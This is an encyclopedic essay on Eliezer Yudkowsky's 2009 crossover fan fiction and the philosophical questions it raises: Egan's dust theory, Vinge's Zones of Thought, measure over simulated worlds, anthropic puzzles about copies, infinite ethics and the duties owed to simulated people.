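# "The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover": Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 story about simulated worlds

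## The story and the novels it joins

"The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover" is fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and the founder of the web forum LessWrong. It is a crossover, a story that combines characters or settings from separate works, in this case Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) and Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The story is about life inside a simulation, a computation that reproduces a world and any minds in it.

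Yudkowsky announced the story on LessWrong on 20 September 2009 and called it his first fan fiction. His fiction page lists it as "Vernor Vinge x Greg Egan crackfic", crackfic being fan fiction built on a deliberately absurd premise. He adds that he meant it as "a bit of utterly deranged fun" and that it ended up as "a deep philosophical exploration". The announcement was a few lines long and sent readers to another site for the text, most likely FanFiction.net, a large public archive. The archive hosts the far longer Harry Potter story he began five months later, according to the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture. The entry says Yudkowsky also goes by the name Less Wrong.

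In the same month as the story, Yudkowsky posted four essays on LessWrong about puzzles closely related to its philosophy. "Forcing Anthropics" and "Outlawing Anthropics" deal with what people may conclude from the mere fact that they exist as observers. "The Lifespan Dilemma" is about how much risk of death is worth taking for an astronomically longer life. "The Anthropic Trilemma", which came out a week after the story, concerns what someone should expect to experience after being copied many times.

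### *Permutation City*

Egan's novel opens in the mid-twenty-first century, when a person can have their brain and body scanned and run as software. Egan calls these people Copies. They think and feel as their originals did, but they live more slowly than people outside because computing power is scarce. They also depend on whoever owns the hardware.

In an experiment, Paul Durham has a Copy of himself count aloud while computers scattered around the world work out its successive states in scrambled order. The Copy notices nothing odd and hears itself count in sequence. Durham concludes that the order and place of the computing make no difference to the experience. He then goes further with the dust theory. If scattered events can add up to a mind, he reasons, perhaps they do so wherever the right pattern can be found among them, even with no computer arranging it.

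Durham acts on it by offering rich Copies a refuge that nobody can ever switch off, a simulated computer that keeps building more of itself at its edges. This is the TVC universe, which Egan names after Alan Turing, John von Neumann and an invented mathematician called Chiang. It is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours by a fixed rule. Because the grid never stops growing, its inhabitants never run short of computing power. Durham runs its opening moments on ordinary hardware and then lets the program stop. If he is right, the pattern carries on anyway. The second half of the novel takes place inside the TVC universe, thousands of years later by its inhabitants' reckoning, so within the fiction Durham is right.

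The refuge also contains the Autoverse, a simulated universe with its own simplified chemistry. Durham hires a programmer, Maria Deluca, to design a planet and a primitive organism from which life there might evolve. An intelligent species does evolve, the Lambertians, who are insect-like beings that think in swarms. They set out to explain where their world came from. When visitors from the refuge present themselves as its makers, the Lambertians reject the idea and find an explanation that needs no makers. Their physics then begins to override the rules of the TVC universe. The computer running the Autoverse breaks down, and its owners, who live inside it, have to launch a new universe without the Autoverse and flee there.

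In Egan's novel, a simulated world contains a computer that runs another simulated world, and by the end the inner world no longer depends on the outer one. Readers who come to the crossover straight from this book would have reason to doubt that a world running a simulation is more real than the world it simulates.

### *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo Award, according to the introduction to *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in Lightspeed. The interviewer credits him with the phrase "the technological singularity", which refers to the idea that machines more intelligent than people would bring changes that people cannot foresee. A novelist who believes this cannot write convincingly about minds far beyond his own, so in the novel Vinge makes the possible level of intelligence depend on location.

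His galaxy is divided into Zones of Thought. In the Unthinking Depths, near the core, even human-level intelligence fails. The Slow Zone surrounds the Depths and includes Earth. Nothing there travels faster than light, and no machine becomes much smarter than a person. Further out, in the Beyond, ships travel faster than light and automation works far better. The Transcend lies past the Beyond and is home to the Powers, superintelligences that lesser beings sometimes deal with but rarely understand.

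A human expedition at the edge of the Transcend opens an ancient archive and wakes the Blight, a malevolent Power that takes over whole civilisations and kills other Powers. One ship escapes, carrying children and, unknown to nearly everyone, the Countermeasure, which was made long ago to stop the Blight. The ship lands near the bottom of the Beyond on the world of the Tines, dog-like animals that form a single mind only in packs. Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian, sets out to reach the ship with Pham Nuwen, a man whom one of the Powers has pieced together from old remains and partly uses as its instrument.

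In the end Pham sets off the Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outward over a large part of the galaxy. This destroys the Blight, but it also strands or kills an enormous number of people whose lives depended on the technology of the Beyond. Pham dies, and Ravna survives among the Tines.

### The crossover

Vinge's galaxy limits thought in each region, while Egan's refuge has no limit on computation. The two settings can fit together, even though joining them looks like a joke about incompatible rules, because an unlimited computer can run any world whose laws can be written as a program. Those laws could in principle include a limit on intelligence in each region, so the Zones could be part of someone's software in Egan's setting.

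The crossover form suits the subject well because Egan's premises explain how two casts could meet. Writers of crossovers normally need a pretext, such as a portal or a spaceship accident. In Egan's fiction, one world may contain the computer that runs the other, and if the dust theory is true, every world that a program could describe already exists, including the ones that people on Earth think of as novels. The crossover, which readers of fan fiction forgive as silly, then follows from a metaphysical hypothesis.

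The title fits too, though it works first as a boast. Fans call a story that mixes many works a "mega crossover", and the title adds "ultimate", "meta" and "finale". Calling the story a finale is also funny because it was Yudkowsky's first attempt at fan fiction. In the LessWrong announcement, he admitted a weakness for audacity and said he could not resist trying to top "the entire...", breaking off before he revealed what he was trying to top.

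The story draws on more than two authors. Readers who discussed it under the announcement recognised many other references. One reader named *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a Japanese animated series about teenagers who pilot giant machines, and *Oh My Goddess!*, a comic about a student who lives with a goddess, and suspected that some of the jokes came from Reddit.

Vinge's Ravna is among the characters, and the plot involves nested levels of reality and the possibility of breaking out of one into the next. Ravna is sure that a person who kept escaping would, after a finite number of steps, reach a level that nobody is simulating.

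The reasoning is that a program needs something to run on, and if that is another program, it needs something to run on too, so there must be a machine at the bottom. A commenter replied with a technique from computer science that complicates this argument. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries it out. It is possible to build an environment in which a running program can always break through to its own interpreter and inspect it, then break through to the interpreter of that one, and so on indefinitely. The system creates each level only when the program enters it.

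Ravna's claim is still strictly true, because only finitely many levels exist at any given time and, as the commenter conceded, a real base lies under them all. But she no longer has any way to recognise that base. An escaper inside such a tower could climb for a lifetime and always find another level, and even one who got out of the tower could not be certain that the place outside had not also just been made. The commenter also shares Ravna's premise that a simulated world needs a machine somewhere underneath it, which Egan's Durham would deny.

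## Whether every possible computation exists, and what running one adds

Ravna is certain that an escaper would eventually reach the real world because she assumes that a simulated world needs a machine to run it. The plot also depends on people inside a simulation being as conscious as people outside, since otherwise nobody would be there to escape. The computer in *Permutation City* never stops growing, so it can hold simulations nested to any depth. A finite computer would soon run out of room, because it has to fit any simulated world into part of its own memory.

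If Durham is right, though, no level needs the one above it, and the base that Ravna is looking for does not matter.

### The argument for dust theory

The argument starts from the idea that a mind is a pattern of computation, so anything that goes through the right states has the same experiences, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. The philosopher John Searle attacked this idea with a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling symbols, without understanding a word. The usual reply is that the man only does the job of a processor, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system. A commenter in *Spoiled Discussion of Permutation City, A Fire Upon The Deep*, a LessWrong thread about the crossover and its two source novels, considers that reply decisive. Another commenter there raises an objection that is harder to answer. A list of computational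 states doesn't include colours or feelings, so anyone who pairs the states with experiences is adding something to the list. Dust theory needs that pairing but doesn't explain it.

The next premise is that the speed, place and order of the states make no difference from inside. This is easiest to see for speed. If a computer pauses for a year between two steps, the Copy cannot notice, because noticing would change its state, and its state does not change during the pause. Much the same applies to place if one computer sends the Copy's current state to another, which continues the computation.

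The order of the states is a harder question, which Durham's experiment is meant to settle. His Copy counts aloud for ten seconds. In the reverse run, the computer begins with the Copy's state at the end of the count, "complete with memories of everything that 'had happened'", as the novel puts it, then works out the state before that, and so on back to the start. People outside would see "ten" come before "nine". But the Copy still hears itself count upwards, because the state in which it says "nine" contains memories of one to eight and no memory of ten, whatever the machine did earlier.

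*Dust*, a critique of the novel on a University of York website, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, including its memories, without first calculating the states that produced those memories. If so, the computer has already run the count in the normal order, and the backwards run may be just a replay. In *The Dust Theory*, a 2007 online FAQ, Egan agrees that jumping straight to the final state would almost certainly be impossible. He mentions that the Hashlife algorithm can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, but he doubts that anything similar would work for a human body.

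Egan suggests a feasible version. The computer would work out the intermediate states in an obscure encoding and use them to reach the final state, which it would write in the ordinary encoding. This removes the impossible jump but leaves open whether the Copy has its experiences during the obscure calculation, the ordinary one, or both.

Egan also concedes that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's starting state determines what it will remember at the end, so it would report an ordinary count even if it had felt nothing during the scrambled part. The Copy in the novel realises this and goes ahead anyway.

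A commenter in *getting over dust theory*, another LessWrong thread, questions whether a single state can be conscious. A moment of experience seems to last between 0.025 and 0.25 seconds and may require thousands or millions of neural events. A defender could respond by shuffling quarter-second blocks instead of instants. That largely saves Durham's experiment, but the defender must then give up the claim that order never matters, because the events inside each block still have to happen in sequence.

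### Doing without the computer

In his last step, Durham replaces the computer with scattered events. The natural objection is that the states of a mind have to cause one another. Egan answers that this misses the point, because the theory holds that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. He says he has never heard a convincing refutation of the theory on purely logical grounds.

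The problem is that patterns are very easy to find. Some code will translate any large collection of events, such as the movements of dust grains, into a man counting to ten. But whoever writes that code must already know the whole sequence, so the man is more in the code than in the dust. One participant in the *Spoiled Discussion* thread proposed that dust contains a structure only if finding it there takes less energy than an efficient computer would need to generate it from scratch.

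Another participant offered a case that makes this test harder to apply. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Suppose someone encrypts a community of uploaded people this way, throws away the key and starts the program. Nobody outside could find the people in any practical amount of time, yet it is hard to believe that throwing away the key killed them. They differ from the man in the dust because a short program would reveal them, even though nobody knows what it is. A typical heap of dust has no such program. If the right test is whether one exists, the third premise fails for most of the minds that Durham hopes to find in the dust.

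Durham's plan to launch the TVC universe and then stop the program has a further problem. If running a world makes it exist, the world should end when the machine stops. If it exists anyway, as numbers are often said to, his launch added nothing. The same thread contains this objection and a deflationary answer, that saying a world exists inside ours means only that something in ours is simulating it. That is a sensible way to use the words, but it gives Durham's customers no reason to expect a future after the program stops.

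Durham also wants the launch to prove that he is not deluded, so he starts the TVC universe in a "Garden-of-Eden" state, which no earlier state could have produced under its rules. He thinks that if he later finds himself in a world whose history leads back to that state, the launch must be the true explanation. In December 2009, three months after the crossover appeared, Egan added a correction from the mathematician Yair Glasner. A theorem by Edward Moore and John Myhill shows that a cellular automaton has Garden-of-Eden states only if some of its states have more than one possible predecessor. An inhabitant might therefore be unable to trace a single history back to the launch.

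### A universe with too much order

Egan does not take dust theory very seriously, and his main reason is empirical. A person could exist, and keep feeling like the same person, in a world much messier than this one. He estimates that among the arrangements of dust that contain such a person, those full of chaotic events outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. Dust theory holds that all of these arrangements are real, so someone who believes it should expect chaos, yet the laws of physics appear simple and the same everywhere.

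The point is older than Egan's page. Geoff Smith (2000) called it a simple probabilistic disproof in a mailing-list message, *Re: Permutation City*. Egan says he wrote the end of the novel, in which the Autoverse overrides the rules of the universe that contains it, to dramatise the same dissatisfaction, which he had never managed to make precise.

In *getting over dust theory*, one reply is that only people in an orderly world would bother to doubt the theory, so the doubters are bound to see order. Others in the thread rightly rejected this. Nobody can observe a world without observers, so being alive is poor evidence about how likely life was. But people could easily have observed a messier world than this one. If a theory's defenders can take for granted whatever its critics see, no observation can count against it.

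Another reply is that ordinary physics has a similar problem. If the universe lasts long enough after reaching thermal equilibrium, random motion will occasionally assemble a working brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. Such brains could outnumber the ones that evolved, so dust theory is not the only theory that needs a rule for weighing observers. But this does little to defend dust theory, because many cosmologists see it as a reason to reject a cosmology if it predicts that most observers are Boltzmann brains.

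Egan's argument about dust theory concerns whether minds scattered across space and time exist. Some readers ignore the theory because nobody could ever interact with such minds, but that is only a reason not to care whether they exist.

### Tegmark and Bostrom

Two better-known ideas are easy to confuse with Egan's. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed in 1998 that every mathematical structure exists physically and that our universe is one of them. Unlike Egan's idea, his does not say that stray events in our universe add up to other people's minds, and it needs no computer. In a 2008 paper he asked whether a simulated world that already exists as mathematics would exist any "more" if somebody also ran it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, is about computers that somebody builds and runs. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations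 become able to simulate their ancestors in detail, almost none of those that can do so choose to, or people like us are almost certainly living in a simulation. He does not claim to know which. His argument shares Durham's first premise, that a computation can be conscious, but it depends on counting simulated people, which is pointless if every possible person exists anyway.

### Measure

The usual solution to Egan's problem is to give each world or experience a weight, called its measure. Without weights, "billions of times more" means little when there are infinitely many worlds of both kinds. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

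A commenter in *getting over dust theory* suggested that if every universe is produced by some Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, the simplest machines might have the most measure. Ray Solomonoff developed the standard formula for a theory of prediction in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to universes in 1997. A world whose shortest program is *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that *n* coin flips would produce that program.

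This deals with the chaotic worlds surprisingly well. Suppose a lawful world takes 100 bits to write down, and each of its chaotic variants breaks the laws at some point with noise that takes another 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible noises, but each reduces its world's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the two cancel. Every variant also needs an instruction to interrupt the laws. If that takes 20 bits, all the variants together have about a millionth of the lawful world's weight, so its inhabitants can expect tomorrow to be normal.

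The formula builds in a preference for simplicity, though, with no explanation of why that preference should hold in reality. It also depends on the programming language, because a command that is short in one language may be long in another. And because it assigns weights to whole worlds, it doesn't address Boltzmann brains inside a lawful world.

These weights can be used to calculate how much running a world adds. A 100-bit world has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a 110-bit world has 2⁻¹¹⁰, so the simpler world weighs 1,024 times as much. Suppose 1,024 different 110-bit host worlds each contain a computer that runs the 100-bit world once. If each host passes on its full weight, together they contribute 1,024 × 2⁻¹¹⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The simulated world already had that much weight from its own short program, so the 1,024 simulations only double it.

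All of this depends on the assumption that a host passes on its full weight, which there is strong reason to doubt. A fairly short program can run every possible program by doing one step of the first, then a step each of the first two, then a step each of the first three, and so on. Suppose this program takes 200 bits and gives its full weight to everything it runs. A chaotic world that needs a million bits would then inherit a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and so would every other world. The total weight would be infinite, and the weighting would no longer suppress the chaotic worlds.

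One way to keep hosts from adding so much weight is to divide each host's weight among the things inside it. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, developed a proposal of this kind. In it, the weight of an experience depends on the length of the program for its world plus the length of the instructions for finding the experience there. If finding the simulation in each host takes 20 extra bits, each host passes on about a millionth of its weight. The 1,024 hosts then add about a millionth to the simulated world's weight instead of doubling it. A stricter view is that running a world adds nothing, because the world was already complete and the computer only lets people outside find out what happens in it.

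The choice matters more for the crossover than for the example, because in a universe with endless computing power, somebody could run the same world again and again. If each run gives the simulated world the host's full weight, the simulated world's total weight grows without limit.

### Yudkowsky's puzzle about copies

Yudkowsky set out a version of this problem in "The Anthropic Trilemma", a week after he posted the story. The puzzle involves a person who is a computer program, and it doesn't assume an infinite collection of worlds. The person buys a lottery ticket and has the computer suspend them until the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the person, lets them enjoy the win for ten seconds, then merges them back into one. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes a single copy.

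Suppose the ticket has a one in a hundred million chance of winning. If we weight each outcome by its probability and by the number of people who wake up to it, winners outnumber losers by about 10,000 to one. If the buyer should therefore expect to wake up rich, and to stay rich afterwards, people could improve their luck in a fair lottery just by arranging to be copied.

Another answer is that the buyer should expect to see a win for ten seconds and then, once the copies have merged, expect to have lost. This keeps the lottery fair but makes the buyer's expectations inconsistent over time. Or one can deny that anyone has a personal future to anticipate. In Yudkowsky's example, it would then make no more sense for him to anticipate being himself in five seconds than to anticipate being Britney Spears.

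Yudkowsky thought that counting a trillion identical copies as one might not solve the puzzle. Each copy could look at a slightly different picture and forget it before the merger, and for those few seconds there would be a trillion different people. He noted that the weights in quantum mechanics seem to avoid the trick, because when a quantum state branches, the branches divide its original weight among them. A rule like Finney and Dai's is somewhat similar. But nobody has shown that ordinary copying works that way, and Yudkowsky left the puzzle unsolved.

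### A universe that simulates itself

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved that it is mathematically possible for a universe to contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer. A simulated world therefore need not sit inside a different, larger one, as Ravna assumes.

Wolpert uses a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 to explain how this could work without infinite memory at once, even though the simulation has to include the computer, which holds the simulation, and so on. Roughly, the theorem is that a program can obtain a full description of itself and calculate with it. A program that prints its own text is a simple case. A self-simulating computer likewise needs only the laws of its universe and a starting state that includes its own program, and it can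 work out the rest step by step.

Such a universe would contain two identical versions of everybody, and Wolpert argues that it makes no sense to ask which of them is really us. Ravna's escaper could leave the simulation for a world exactly like the simulated one, and nothing in that world would show whether it was also a simulation.

The proof assumes that a computer can calculate everything the laws of the universe do, and that the universe has room for a computer whose memory can grow without limit. Egan's TVC universe meets both conditions by design, but ours may meet neither. In 2025, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated how much energy it would take to simulate our universe, and concluded that no universe with the same physical properties could run the simulation. His result doesn't rule out a host universe with different physics, like the one Egan invented.

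## What a choice changes if every world exists

At the end of Vinge's novel, Pham Nuwen destroys the Blight at the cost of a vast number of lives. The choice is terrible because he has only one galaxy to save. Egan's premises make the choice seem pointless, because if every world that a program could describe exists, then Pham acts in one galaxy and holds back in another, where the Blight wins, and the victims in both are real.

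Other science fiction writers have worried about this. In Larry Niven's "All the Myriad Ways" (1968), a detective investigates a wave of suicides that follows the discovery of parallel worlds, and suspects that people no longer see any point in making decisions. Egan's "Singleton" (2002) is about a man so troubled by his other selves making worse choices that he builds an artificial child whose decisions do not split into different branches.

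The general argument has four steps:

1. Every possible world exists.
2. So every good and bad experience happens, whatever anyone does.
3. So no choice changes the overall amount of good or bad.
4. A choice matters only if it changes that amount, so no choice matters.

### Changing how much weight an outcome has

One reply is that even though every experience happens, the overall amount of good and bad need not be fixed, because outcomes have weights and choices may change those weights.

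The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics gives the clearest example. An event with several possible outcomes produces a branch for each, and the weights of the branches add up to one. Suppose a surgeon chooses between two operations. After the first, the patient lives in branches with a total weight of 0.9, and after the second, in branches with a total weight of 0.1. The patient lives in some branches and dies in others either way, but if survival is worth 100 and death 0, the first operation has a weighted value of 90 and the second 10.

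Yudkowsky took this view in his 2008 essay "Living in Many Worlds". He advised readers who imagine something awful in a branch with a quadrillionth of the weight to feel a quadrillionth as bad about it or, if they can't, not to think about it.

But the weights may be as fixed as the worlds. If a world's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, the surgeon can't change that weight and seems only to find out which world this is. It is also unclear why weight should matter morally, since a patient in a low-weight branch feels as much pain as any other.

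### Deciding for every copy

The surgeon can answer the first of these objections by rejecting the second step of the argument, that everything happens "whatever anyone does". In every possible world, a calculator that correctly multiplies 7 by 8 shows 56. Likewise, if the surgeon's reasoning is a computation, it reaches the same decision wherever it occurs. In the worlds where the patient gets the other operation, the surgeon is somewhat different or something interferes. The weight of good outcomes is fixed, but it is fixed partly by the decision this reasoning reaches.

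Wei Dai defended a similar view in 2010. He argued that people should consider themselves to be all of their copies at once and choose for all of them, instead of assigning probabilities to which copy they are. He thought they should give more weight to the copies whose decisions have the consequences they care about most.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a universe containing infinitely many people very much like you. You are deciding whether to spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. Your donating would be strong evidence that they donate too, so on some theories of decision-making, you should treat your donation as saving infinitely many lives and cancelling infinitely many holidays. Carlsmith asks whether one infinity outweighs the other, and on what grounds.

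If every world exists, the difficulty gets worse. Some of your copies live in worlds where the same donation pays for a murder, and there are infinitely many of those copies too, so counting copies gives no reason to donate. The natural response is that worlds where charity reliably backfires need more complicated programs and so have less weight. That may be right, but anyone who reasons this way still needs the weights and a reason to care about them.

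### Caring about the people within reach

The last reply is to reject the fourth step. A woman who pulls a child out of a river has done something for that child. She was never trying to improve the sum over all worlds, so it is odd to tell her that the rescue didn't matter because the universe contains as much drowning as before.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay contains a similar idea. He suggested that if there are many worlds, creating as many people as possible matters less, since plenty of possible people already exist elsewhere. The remaining goal is to make life go as well as possible, on average, in the future worlds that one is responsible for.

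But it is hard to say where responsibility stops. One LessWrong commenter, a former utilitarian, wanted to add up joy and suffering locally but could find no principled way to draw the boundaries when worlds may be nested or infinite. If our own universe is infinite, even a sum over one world has the same problem. A boundary can also be self-serving. In a discussion of simulated people, another commenter gave priority to their own level of reality and expected the residents of every other level to do the same. Anyone who runs a simulation could use that rule to excuse whatever they did to the people inside it.

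Still, this seems the most natural reply for someone who wasn't already a strict utilitarian. It explains why the rescue matters without a theory of weights, but not how people should choose when their actions affect infinitely many others.

### Why infinite totals don't help

Suppose infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1, and someone can rescue 1,000 more, raising their welfare from 0 to 1. Total welfare is infinite with or without the rescue. Subtracting a billion wouldn't change it either, so a person who ranks outcomes by total welfare has to be indifferent to both rescue and genocide. Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis" and thinks that any theory that adds up welfare must solve it or be rejected.

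Carlsmith is not very worried by this particular problem. He would judge an action by how much good it adds ("size of drop, not size of bucket"), and the rescue adds 1,000. This works whenever an action affects a finite number of people by a finite amount.

It fails when the difference is infinite. Take a world with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add them in the order +2, −1, +2, −1, the total grows forever. If we take three of the −1s after each +2, the total falls forever. Nothing about the people makes one order correct.

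So perhaps we should give up on totals and just say which worlds are better than others. Carlsmith starts with two principles that are hard to deny. Under his version of Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, one world is better if it is better for infinitely many of them and worse for nobody. Under agent-neutrality, it doesn't matter who has which life, so two worlds are equally good if we can pair everyone in one with someone in the other who has the same welfare, leaving nobody out.

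These principles contradict each other. We can show this with two worlds that contain the same people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first world, every fourth person (1, 5, 9 and so on) has a good life. In the second, every second person (1, 3, 5 and so on) does. Everyone else has a welfare of 0. The second world is better for 3, 7, 11 and infinitely many others, and worse for nobody, so it is better by Pareto. But we can also pair each person in the first world with someone in the second who has the same welfare: 1 with 1, 5 with 3, 9 with 5 and so on, and likewise for everyone at 0. The worlds are therefore equally good by agent-neutrality.

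Carlsmith reports that more people give up agent-neutrality than Pareto, because refusing to help infinitely many people when it would make no one worse off seems absurd. He finds both principles appealing. A weaker form of neutrality, which allows only finitely many people to swap places, is consistent with Pareto. But the economists Luc Lauwers and William Zame have shown that no one can explicitly write down a ranking that satisfies Pareto and this weaker neutrality and also compares every pair of worlds, even though a mathematical axiom guarantees that such rankings exist.

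A common form of the nothing-matters argument also uses the pairing trick. The former utilitarian suggested that if every possible mental state exists, the good ones and the bad ones should match up one to one, leaving a perfect balance. But if a world with ten happy people for every unhappy one is repeated forever, we can still pair each happy person with a different unhappy one, because both groups are infinite. The pairing shows that the two groups are the same size in the mathematician's sense, but concluding that they cancel out requires a further moral principle.

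Some philosophers propose a repair that adds up the welfare inside a sphere growing from some starting point, and prefers the world whose sum eventually stays ahead. This gives sensible answers in ordinary cases, but the result can depend on where people are. If infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones sit in a line, with two happy people for each unhappy one, the sum grows without limit. If the same people are rearranged with two unhappy people for each happy one, the sum falls without limit, though nobody's life has changed. The method is even less useful for separate universes, because a sphere can't grow from one into another.

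Another fix is to give people less weight the longer the instructions for finding them, as Finney and Dai's rule does. The sum is then finite as long as there is a limit to how good or bad a life can be. But a person whose instructions are ten bits longer counts for only 1/1,024 as much, so someone following the rule would let 1,000 such people suffer to spare one person with the shorter instructions.

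People also disagree about what to count. Carlsmith describes infinitely many immortal people who all start out happy. Each day, one more becomes sad forever. On any day, only finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy, yet every person gets a finite stretch of happiness followed by endless misery. Carlsmith thinks we should judge by the people and not the days, which makes this a dreadful world.

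Another problem is that if an infinite good is infinitely valuable, any chance of it, however small, is worth any finite sacrifice. Carlsmith's example of such a good is a slightly happy lizard that floats in space forever. Someone who reasons this way would give up a utopia lasting trillions of years for a negligible chance of creating the lizard.

Everybody would choose an infinite heaven over an infinite hell, and Carlsmith treats that as evidence that a good ethical theory has to fit, rather than concluding that nothing matters. He thinks infinities rule out a simple utilitarianism that just accepts its odd consequences, and that they cause trouble for other moral theories too. He advises helping civilisation reach a wiser future that can handle such questions better. That is reasonable, but someone who believed that every world exists would want to know why it matters whether ours is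 one of the worlds that gets there.

### What the person running a simulation owes

In Yudkowsky's short story "Non-Player Character", which he lists on the same page as the crossover, a player sees a game character looking out of the screen with a pleading expression and thinks "Plot point". That is the right reaction if the character is only a picture and a script. But if she is a conscious person, the player may have duties to her, and what they are depends partly on what running her world does.

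The simplest view is that a simulated world exists only while something runs it. If so, starting the program creates people, and whoever starts it is responsible for the suffering that follows. Pausing it harms nobody inside if someone restarts it. Ending it causes no pain but takes away everyone's future, which is much of what is wrong with killing a person in their sleep.

Egan later judged his own work by a similar standard. In his FAQ on dust theory, he regretted treating the evolution of the Lambertians so uncritically. Evolving intelligent life from microbes would involve immense suffering, and he thought anyone who did it deliberately would be morally bankrupt. His story "Crystal Nights" (2008) is about a rich man who does almost exactly that.

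If the simulated world exists anyway and running it adds nothing, the operator is more like a journalist photographing a disaster. Starting the program creates no victims and ending it kills nobody, but she cannot help anyone either. If she edits the program so that a drowning child reaches the bank, she is now watching a different world that also existed already, and the first child still drowns. The same argument would excuse murder in our world. If every world exists as mathematics, ours does too, and a murderer could say that the victim's survival and death both existed already. Anyone who rejects that defence from the murderer should also reject it from the operator.

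Under Finney and Dai's rule, running a simulation of a world adds some weight to that world. A lawful world in which a child drowns may already have far more weight than any single simulation can add, but the operator still decides whether the weight her computer adds goes to a drowning or a rescue. If the instructions for finding the simulated child are as long as those for finding a child in the operator's own town, the two rescues count equally.

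The rule has an uglier consequence when there are many copies. A LessWrong draft on "ethical zombies" and reality fluid, the forum's informal name for measure, describes a case in which someone simulates a person a billion times and tortures one of the copies. If the copies share a fixed amount of reality, this is equivalent to exposing one person to a one-in-a-billion risk of torture, and people accept worse risks every day. With enough copies, the victim could hardly matter, even while begging for mercy. The draft presents this conclusion as repugnant but identifies no mistake in the reasoning.

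The comparison with risk may be mistaken. When people take a one-in-a-billion chance of torture, almost certainly nobody gets tortured, but in the simulation somebody certainly does. The two are equivalent only if the other copies' comfort dilutes the victim's pain, which is the point in dispute.

A related question is whether a second run of a happy life is worth as much as the first. Dai's essay "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity", posted four days after the crossover, is relevant, although it is not a reply to the story. *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity*, a later LessWrong post, presents it as a response to an earlier Yudkowsky essay on why people will not pay much more to save many lives than to save a few. Dai pointed out that people also won't pay 100 times as much to see a film 100 times, and nobody calls that an error. He asked for an argument for valuing each life equally that would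 not also apply to each viewing of the film. He didn't discuss copies, but his question applies to them too, because the value of a repeated life might be like that of a second stranger's life or like that of a second viewing.

People inside a simulation might have duties too. In the discussion of the draft, one participant imagined learning that our Earth is a simulation and that we can destroy it to protect the outer world. If we refuse, there is a two-in-three chance that both worlds will be destroyed. Someone who only wants to minimise the expected loss should destroy our Earth unless it is worth more than twice as much as the outer world. The participant objected to that kind of reasoning, and also pointed out that the only evidence for the outer world would be a message on a gold tablet, which is a good reason not to destroy our Earth.

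About fifteen years after his 2010 comment, Dai drew a gentler conclusion, writing that he now gave his copies in simulations roughly the same importance as those in base universes, which nobody is simulating. He had come to think that some universes probably have vastly more computing power than ours, and that their inhabitants might run simulations for many reasons, including curiosity about aliens, entertainment and altruism. He also thought that his own good luck was more likely in a simulation, and that influencing base reality was less promising because our civilisation was handling the arrival of advanced AI so badly.

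Dai's point about luck sounds like an estimate of the probability that he is in a simulation, the kind of estimate his 2010 view was meant to avoid. He could restate it as a claim that more of the copies with his luck are simulated. Another commenter doubted that anyone could reason reliably about universes with so much computing power. Dai agreed that it was very difficult and said this was only his best guess. He now writes partly for whoever may be running the simulation, hoping they will find his ideas interesting even if people here ignore them.

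## The story's place in rationalist fiction and how readers use it

Yudkowsky had been turning philosophical puzzles into stories for some time before the crossover. In *Three Worlds Collide*, from early 2009, humans meet aliens who eat most of their own children and think it right. They then meet a second species that wants to abolish suffering and would alter both humans and the child-eating aliens to do it. In one of the two endings, the human crew blow up a star to cut the second species off from the rest of humanity, killing everyone who has not left in time. Their choice resembles Pham Nuwen's in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, although the second species means well, while Pham's enemy is a mass murderer. Yudkowsky calls *Three Worlds Collide* the most controversial story he has written.

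### What counts as rationalist fiction

In March 2009, six months before the crossover, Yudkowsky asked LessWrong readers for examples of what he called *Rationalist Fiction*. The term now covers stories whose characters solve problems by reasoning that the reader could follow. Sherlock Holmes did not meet Yudkowsky's standard, because Holmes finds the right clues and reaches the right conclusions as if by magic, and readers cannot do the same themselves.

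Yudkowsky's model was A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, whose hero, like others in his society, has trained in General Semantics, a real system of thought devised by Alfred Korzybski. Van Vogt explains some of the techniques and shows the hero using them when he needs them. Yudkowsky could think of only one other work of science fiction or fantasy that did all of this, Marc Stiegler's *David's Sling*. He would have added several more, including Egan's *Distress*, if a story only had to convey what it is like to reason well.

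Many fans of the genre now also expect an attentive reader to be able to solve the problem before the characters do. Yudkowsky's post contains no such rule, but a commenter who defended Holmes came close to it. The commenter wrote that Holmes usually explains one deduction early in a story, and the reader's challenge is to make the next one before he does, from clues in the text. Yudkowsky later took this approach in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, telling readers that its mysteries were solvable and that he meant them to be solved. In 2015, with Harry facing death near the end, he gave readers 60 hours to find a way out and said they would get a shorter, sadder ending if they failed.

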